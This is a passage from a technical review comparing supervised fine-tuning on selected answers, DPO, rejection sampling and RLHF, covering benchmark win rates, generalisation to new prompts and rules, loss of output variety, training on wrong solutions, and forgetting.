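where r is the answer's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates. Accepted answers follow q, the best possible model under RLHF's penalty. In the four-answer example with β = 1, it accepts D every time, C 37% of the time, B 14% and A 5%. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities and rescaling gives exactly the distribution that RLHF aims for at that β. Only about 23% of samples pass, so the method uses more generated answers to avoid reinforcement learning.

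The researchers drew 64 candidates per prompt and used this rule to keep 8. They then used a ranking model, trained on the human choices, to label pairs of these 8, and trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the pairs with a DPO-style loss. With a very small β, the rule would keep only the highest-scoring answers. A β of 0.5 worked better than 0 or 0.05, probably because always keeping the highest-scoring answers relies too heavily on the ranking model.

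A large Google language model compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with the dataset's reference summaries. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the answers that a ranking model ranked highest won 53.8% of comparisons, while direct preference optimization (DPO) on the human preference pairs won 67.7%. Applying DPO's loss to the model's own answers, labelled by the ranking model, raised the win rate to 69.0%, and statistical rejection sampling raised it to 71.9%.

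In dialogue, however, DPO on the human pairs won only 24.0% of comparisons against the answers that people had preferred in the dataset, slightly less than the 25.0% for SFT on the top picks. When the ranking model labelled the language model's own answers, training with DPO's loss won 39.6%, and statistical rejection sampling won 41.0%. All of these methods used the same human choices, so most of the gain over DPO on the human pairs came from using those choices to label new answers closer to what the language model writes.

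In both tasks, training on pairs of the model's own answers beat SFT on the best of those answers by about 15 points. Ahmadian and colleagues found a much smaller gain, 0.8 to 4.7 points, for RLOO over RAFT. Their version of RAFT generated new answers throughout training, while Liu, Zhao and colleagues gave SFT a single round of answers. Generating new answers may make up for some of what SFT loses by ignoring rejected ones.

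Human raters didn't always agree with the automatic judge. The judge scored applying DPO's loss to the model's own answers slightly higher than DPO itself, but when raters chose among three summaries, they picked that method's summary only 10% of the time and DPO's 21% of the time. They picked the summary from statistical rejection sampling 48% of the time. A lead of a point or two from an automatic judge is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

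### Text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

OpenAI's two models are a famous comparison between FeedME and PPO, but other differences in their training confound it.

Scale compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 when the latter came out. One task was to label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be due to chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and roughly as accurate as text-davinci-002 was with examples.

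The newer model was also better at rhyme and metre, but it wrote about 65% more text than text-davinci-002 for the same prompts. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model.

These results are consistent with PPO making a model better at following a bare instruction. Responses also got longer, as they did in AlpacaFarm, but the results can't show that PPO caused either change. Scale had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells data labelling and had supplied OpenAI's human feedback.

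### The number of judgements

AlpacaFarm, the DPO paper and SLiC-HF each compare SFT on human picks with other methods at a single number of judgements, so they don't show whether SFT's disadvantage grows or shrinks with more judgements. All three date from 2023, and the language models they trained on human picks had at most 7 billion parameters.

Khaki and colleagues used two reward models, one trained only on WebGPT and a public one trained on much more human data. Comparing them gives limited evidence about the value of more judgements. Switching to the public model raised PPO's win rate by 4.7 points and that of SFT on the best of 16 by 2.8, but both changes are small compared with the margin of error. Aouad and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues plotted curves for larger numbers of labels, but mainly for methods with a reward model, so the curves don't show where fine-tuning on preferred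 answers would level off.

The gap probably widens with more judgements, because additional judgements improve a reward model but can't raise the two-thirds limit on one round of picking from pairs.

With only a few hundred judgements, fine-tuning on the preferred answers might instead do better than reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. This is more likely if a stronger model wrote the answers.

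## How well each method carries over to new prompts

The second claim in the 2023 argument is that a model trained only on picked answers does poorly on prompts it hasn't seen. These prompts may be of the same kind as the training prompts or of a new kind. For a model trained to summarise Reddit posts, another Reddit post is the same kind and a news article is a new kind. People may also ask the model to do something it could do before the training, such as arithmetic, and find that it no longer can.

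Liu and colleagues tested only new prompts of the same kind as those in training. Their summary and dialogue tests used the validation splits of the training datasets, so Chain of Hindsight's lead over SFT in those tests is not evidence that SFT on picked answers fails on unfamiliar tasks.

Later researchers tested models on unfamiliar tasks, but mostly after SFT on demonstrations or a stronger model's answers. If SFT does badly in such a test, the cause may be its loss function or the fact that the training answers came from outside the model. Only the loss function would also affect a model trained on answers picked from its own output.

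*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for RLHF on new prompts of the same kind as those in training. The gap between results on the training data and on new data is at most of order 1/√n for n examples, so four times the data halves the bound. The proof uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model depends on any single training example. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the data cover those features well. The result applies only to RLHF, so it can't be used to rank the two methods.

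### From Reddit posts to news articles

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF with PPO, using LLaMA 7B. For summaries, the SFT model was trained on human-written summaries of about 120,000 Reddit posts, and the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. For general instructions, the researchers used AlpacaFarm's released models, whose SFT training data were answers from text-davinci-003, a stronger model. In both cases RLHF started from the SFT model, so it benefited from extra human judgements, as InstructGPT did.

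GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers. The researchers then measured the generalisation gap, which is the drop in win rate from familiar to new kinds of prompt.

For summaries, the new prompts were news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Best-of-16 did best on both Reddit posts and news, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The gap between results on Reddit and on news was about the same for all three, so RLHF kept its lead over SFT but didn't carry over to new prompts any better.

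The reward model's ability to judge summaries transferred well to news, apparently better than the SFT model's ability to write them. The reward model predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news, where people also agree with each other less often. Best-of-16's performance fell about as much as that of the SFT model that wrote its candidates, so Kirk and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the SFT model.

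A small check with human judges weakens the result for news. On 25 articles, RLHF had a win rate of 24% and SFT 8% when GPT-4 judged, but both had 30% when people judged. With 50 human verdicts per model, the check could have missed a real difference, but RLHF's advantage may be smaller with human judges than with GPT-4.

The milder test of the instruction models was AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from several public datasets. The generalisation gap was again similar for all three methods, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT was about 3.5 points higher than on familiar instructions. The harder test used instructions with several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. RLHF generalised much better than SFT on these. Length may explain part of the difference, since requests with several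 parts need longer answers and PPO had made AlpacaFarm's answers much longer.

AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers evaluated Binary FeedME, which is SFT on a model's own human-picked answers, on the same collection of instructions as the milder test. It did not beat the starting model under this mild change of prompts. It has no score on familiar instructions, so it may have transferred badly or learned little in the first place.

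Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models of five sizes on part of the Reddit data and tested them on the rest. In one split they trained on short posts and tested on long ones, in another they separated posts by sentiment, and in a third they trained on a forum about relationships and tested on other forums. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-n again beat RLHF, which beat SFT, on all three splits. A reward model trained on the same collection of human comparisons scored the outputs. This probably favoured best-of-n and RLHF, which both used a reward model.

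### The loss of variety

RLHF's better answers were also much less varied. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed. One score is the number of distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length. Another is one minus the average similarity in meaning, as computed by a separate language model. The table gives results for three of the OPT models. Higher scores mean more variety.

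| Model size | Variety of wording, SFT | Variety of wording, RLHF | Variety of meaning, SFT | Variety of meaning, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The largest RLHF model gave nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as those of the SFT model. Both scored 0.87 for variety of wording and 0.73 for variety of meaning. In the LLaMA models, RLHF also slightly reduced variety across posts. Kirk and colleagues take this reduction as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model tends towards one style of answer whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 didn't show the same drop, so using a reward model can't be the only cause.

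The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety in initial tests on the instruction models. They suspect their measures, which suit short texts, don't work well on longer answers.

Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β from 0.01 to 1 made the summaries worse and less varied. A large enough penalty should restore most of the variety, because the ideal solution, q, moves back towards the SFT model as β grows. These runs had probably ended far from q.

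This loss of variety hardly matters to someone who wants one good summary, but it matters more for writing stories and for best-of-n sampling, which gains little from choosing among sixteen near-identical candidates.

Picking preferred answers can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In the four-answer example, two samples from the original model match 30% of the time. One ideal round of picking from pairs lowers this to 27%, because it takes probability away from the most common answer. After two rounds it is 34%, close to the 32% for RLHF's ideal solution at β = 1, which has a similar KL divergence. After three rounds it reaches 47%. In this example, the loss of variety depends much more on how far training moves the model than on the method.

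Text-davinci-002 gave unusually uniform answers, although OpenAI had trained it with FeedME, not RLHF. One round of picking the preferred answer from pairs would be unlikely to make answers this uniform. FeedME's stricter selection may have narrowed the range of answers more, or the model may have learned the uniformity from its training targets, which came from earlier models.

RLHF also has a feedback loop that a single round of SFT lacks, because an answer that becomes more common appears more often in the next batch of samples. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety after each stage of training in a controlled set-up and found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole answers.

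### Changing the rules of a task

The best-known comparison of how the two kinds of training generalise uses no human judgements. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks, then tested it on the same tasks with different rules.

In the first task, the model is given four playing cards and has to write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The second task is to follow directions through city streets. In training, the model turns by compass direction, such as "north", and in the test it has to use relative directions, such as "left". The prompt always states the current rule. Both tasks come in text and image versions, and the researchers also tested visual changes, from black to red cards and from New York to other cities.

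Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of compute in the tests of new rules. SFT then trained the model on expert demonstrations, while reinforcement learning used PPO with rewards from a program that checked each formula or move.

| Test | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
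| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The figures for navigation with new directions are the share of individual moves that were correct. The test in new cities had only 18 routes, so SFT's drop there is a difference of one route.

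In the tests with new rules, most of the gap between the two methods comes from SFT lowering accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy with new card values by only 3 to 3.5 points, while SFT cut the text navigation model's accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%. The rule never changed during training, so the model could reduce the SFT loss without reading it. But reinforcement learning also trained on a single rule, so this can't be the whole explanation.

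Letting the model try a problem several times seems to have helped, with a program that checked each answer and reported whether it was right. For the same total computing, reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the new card values by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts per problem during training, but by only 0.48 points when it had one.

To see whether SFT failed because its data lacked this kind of practice, Chu and colleagues added earlier mistakes and the checker's messages to the SFT prompts. Performance under the new rule still fell. They conclude that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from its data, but one alternative dataset is weak evidence for such a general claim. Their experiments did not include SFT on correct solutions the model had written itself, which would be a more relevant test of fine-tuning on preferred answers.

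SFT was still necessary before reinforcement learning. Without it, the original model answered the card problems in long, unstructured text that the program couldn't score, and every run failed. Too much SFT was also harmful, because reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under new rules once the model had overfitted to the old ones.

### Changing the data or the loss

Later work suggests SFT's weakness is at least partly fixable. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and narrows the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also points to evidence that, in fairly small models, SFT on a stronger model's answers can beat reinforcement learning at reasoning.

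Other researchers change the loss. Jiang and colleagues explain why this might help by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. For a target t, the direction in which SFT pushes the parameters is

∇ log p(t | x) = E[(1(y = t) / p(y | x)) ∇ log p(y | x)]

where E is an average over answers y that the model itself would write, and 1(y = t) equals one if the answer is the target and zero otherwise. SFT therefore acts like reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for the target and nothing for any other answer. A target with a probability of one in ten gets a reward of 10, and one with a probability of one in a thousand gets 1,000. The model is pulled hardest towards the answers least like its own.

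Jiang and colleagues define supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as training on expert demonstrations, which may be very unlike the model's own answers. They describe three methods that modify it. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, with the aim of improving generalisation. iw-SFT treats SFT on selected data as an approximation to reinforcement learning and adds weights to make the approximation closer. GEM rewards variety in the model's predictions to reduce overfitting.

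The problem is smaller when the model wrote the targets itself, because an answer then appears among the candidates with probability p, which cancels the factor of 1/p. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, since the model then changes while the stored answers stay the same.

Kirk and colleagues mention a hypothesis that SFT on other people's texts trains a model to state things its own knowledge doesn't support, and that RLHF doesn't force it to do so. Self-written targets may avoid this problem because a model's own answers are more likely to reflect what it already knows, although a judge may still pick a lucky guess.

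### Imitating wrong answers

If SFT on good answers alone generalises poorly, adding bad ones might help. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Mistakes*. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to maths problems and sorted these by whether the final result was right. They then fine-tuned weaker models on only the correct solutions or only the wrong ones. The models were trained to imitate the wrong solutions in the same way as the correct ones, with no negative gradient and no label marking them as wrong.

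| Model | Maths, after correct solutions (%) | Maths, after wrong solutions (%) | General reasoning, after correct solutions (%) | General reasoning, after wrong solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

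On three general reasoning benchmarks, the models trained on wrong maths solutions scored 12 points higher on average than those trained on correct ones. Training on both kinds together did about as well as training on the wrong ones alone. The effect was much smaller when the training problems came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Models trained on wrong solutions to those problems scored an average of 2.0 points higher on maths, and the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better with correct ones.

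Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions often contain sound steps and are more varied than correct ones, so training on them makes the model slower to overfit to a few patterns. Their method, GLOW, trains on all the solutions and gives more weight to those whose loss has fallen least since the previous pass. Qwen2.5 7B scored 5.5 points higher on unfamiliar tasks when trained with GLOW than with SFT on correct solutions.

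Some of the solutions marked wrong may have been correct. When the researchers had another model sort 3,660 of them by type of error, it put 2,599, or 71%, under "evaluation system", 195 under logic and 27 under calculation. If "evaluation system" means what it suggests, many of these solutions failed because of how the software checked them. The stronger model also probably failed more often on difficult problems, so the advantage may come partly from the problems' difficulty rather than from the mistakes.

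These results support the view that discarding bad answers can harm generalisation. They do not support Liu and colleagues' explanation that a model needs bad answers to recognise errors, because Tian and colleagues' models never learned which solutions were wrong. The finding may not apply to human preferences, because in the February version of the Chain of Hindsight paper, SFT on unlabelled preferred and rejected answers did worse than SFT on preferred answers alone.

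### Forgetting earlier abilities

Tian and colleagues' results also include a case of forgetting in which SFT on wrong maths solutions did less damage than SFT on correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 42.0% after SFT on correct solutions, but only to 62.1% after SFT on wrong ones.

In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that online reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh samples, causes less forgetting. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert discusses forgetting in supervised fine-tuning together with the KL penalty, as part of the wider question of how training changes a model's distribution of answers.

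KL divergence, which here measures how far training moves a model from its starting point, gives a reason to expect the source of the target answers to matter. Suppose a person's writing differs from the model's by an average of 0.1 nats per token. A model that learns to imitate that person's 200-token answers perfectly moves 20 nats. One ideal round of training on the preferred answer from each pair of the model's own answers moves it at most 0.193 nats, about a hundredth as far, and leaves features that don't affect people's choices the same on average.

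By this reasoning, fine-tuning a model on answers picked from its own samples should provide much of the protection that reinforcement learning gets from fresh samples. The reasoning would apply less to FeedME, whose targets came from several models. Real training also falls short of the ideal, because SFT can memorise accidental details of particular answers and nothing in its loss limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Even a small KL divergence on the training prompts doesn't guarantee small changes on other prompts.

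Kirk et al., Chu et al. and Tian et al. all took their SFT targets from people, experts or stronger models, so their experiments don't test this prediction. A direct test would train one model on its own answers, picked by people, another on demonstrations, and a third by RLHF. It would stop training each model at the same quality on the trained task, then compare their scores on unrelated benchmarks.

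Fresh samples are not enough to prevent forgetting if the judge is poor. Oh and colleagues showed this in experiments with online DPO, where benchmark scores fell.
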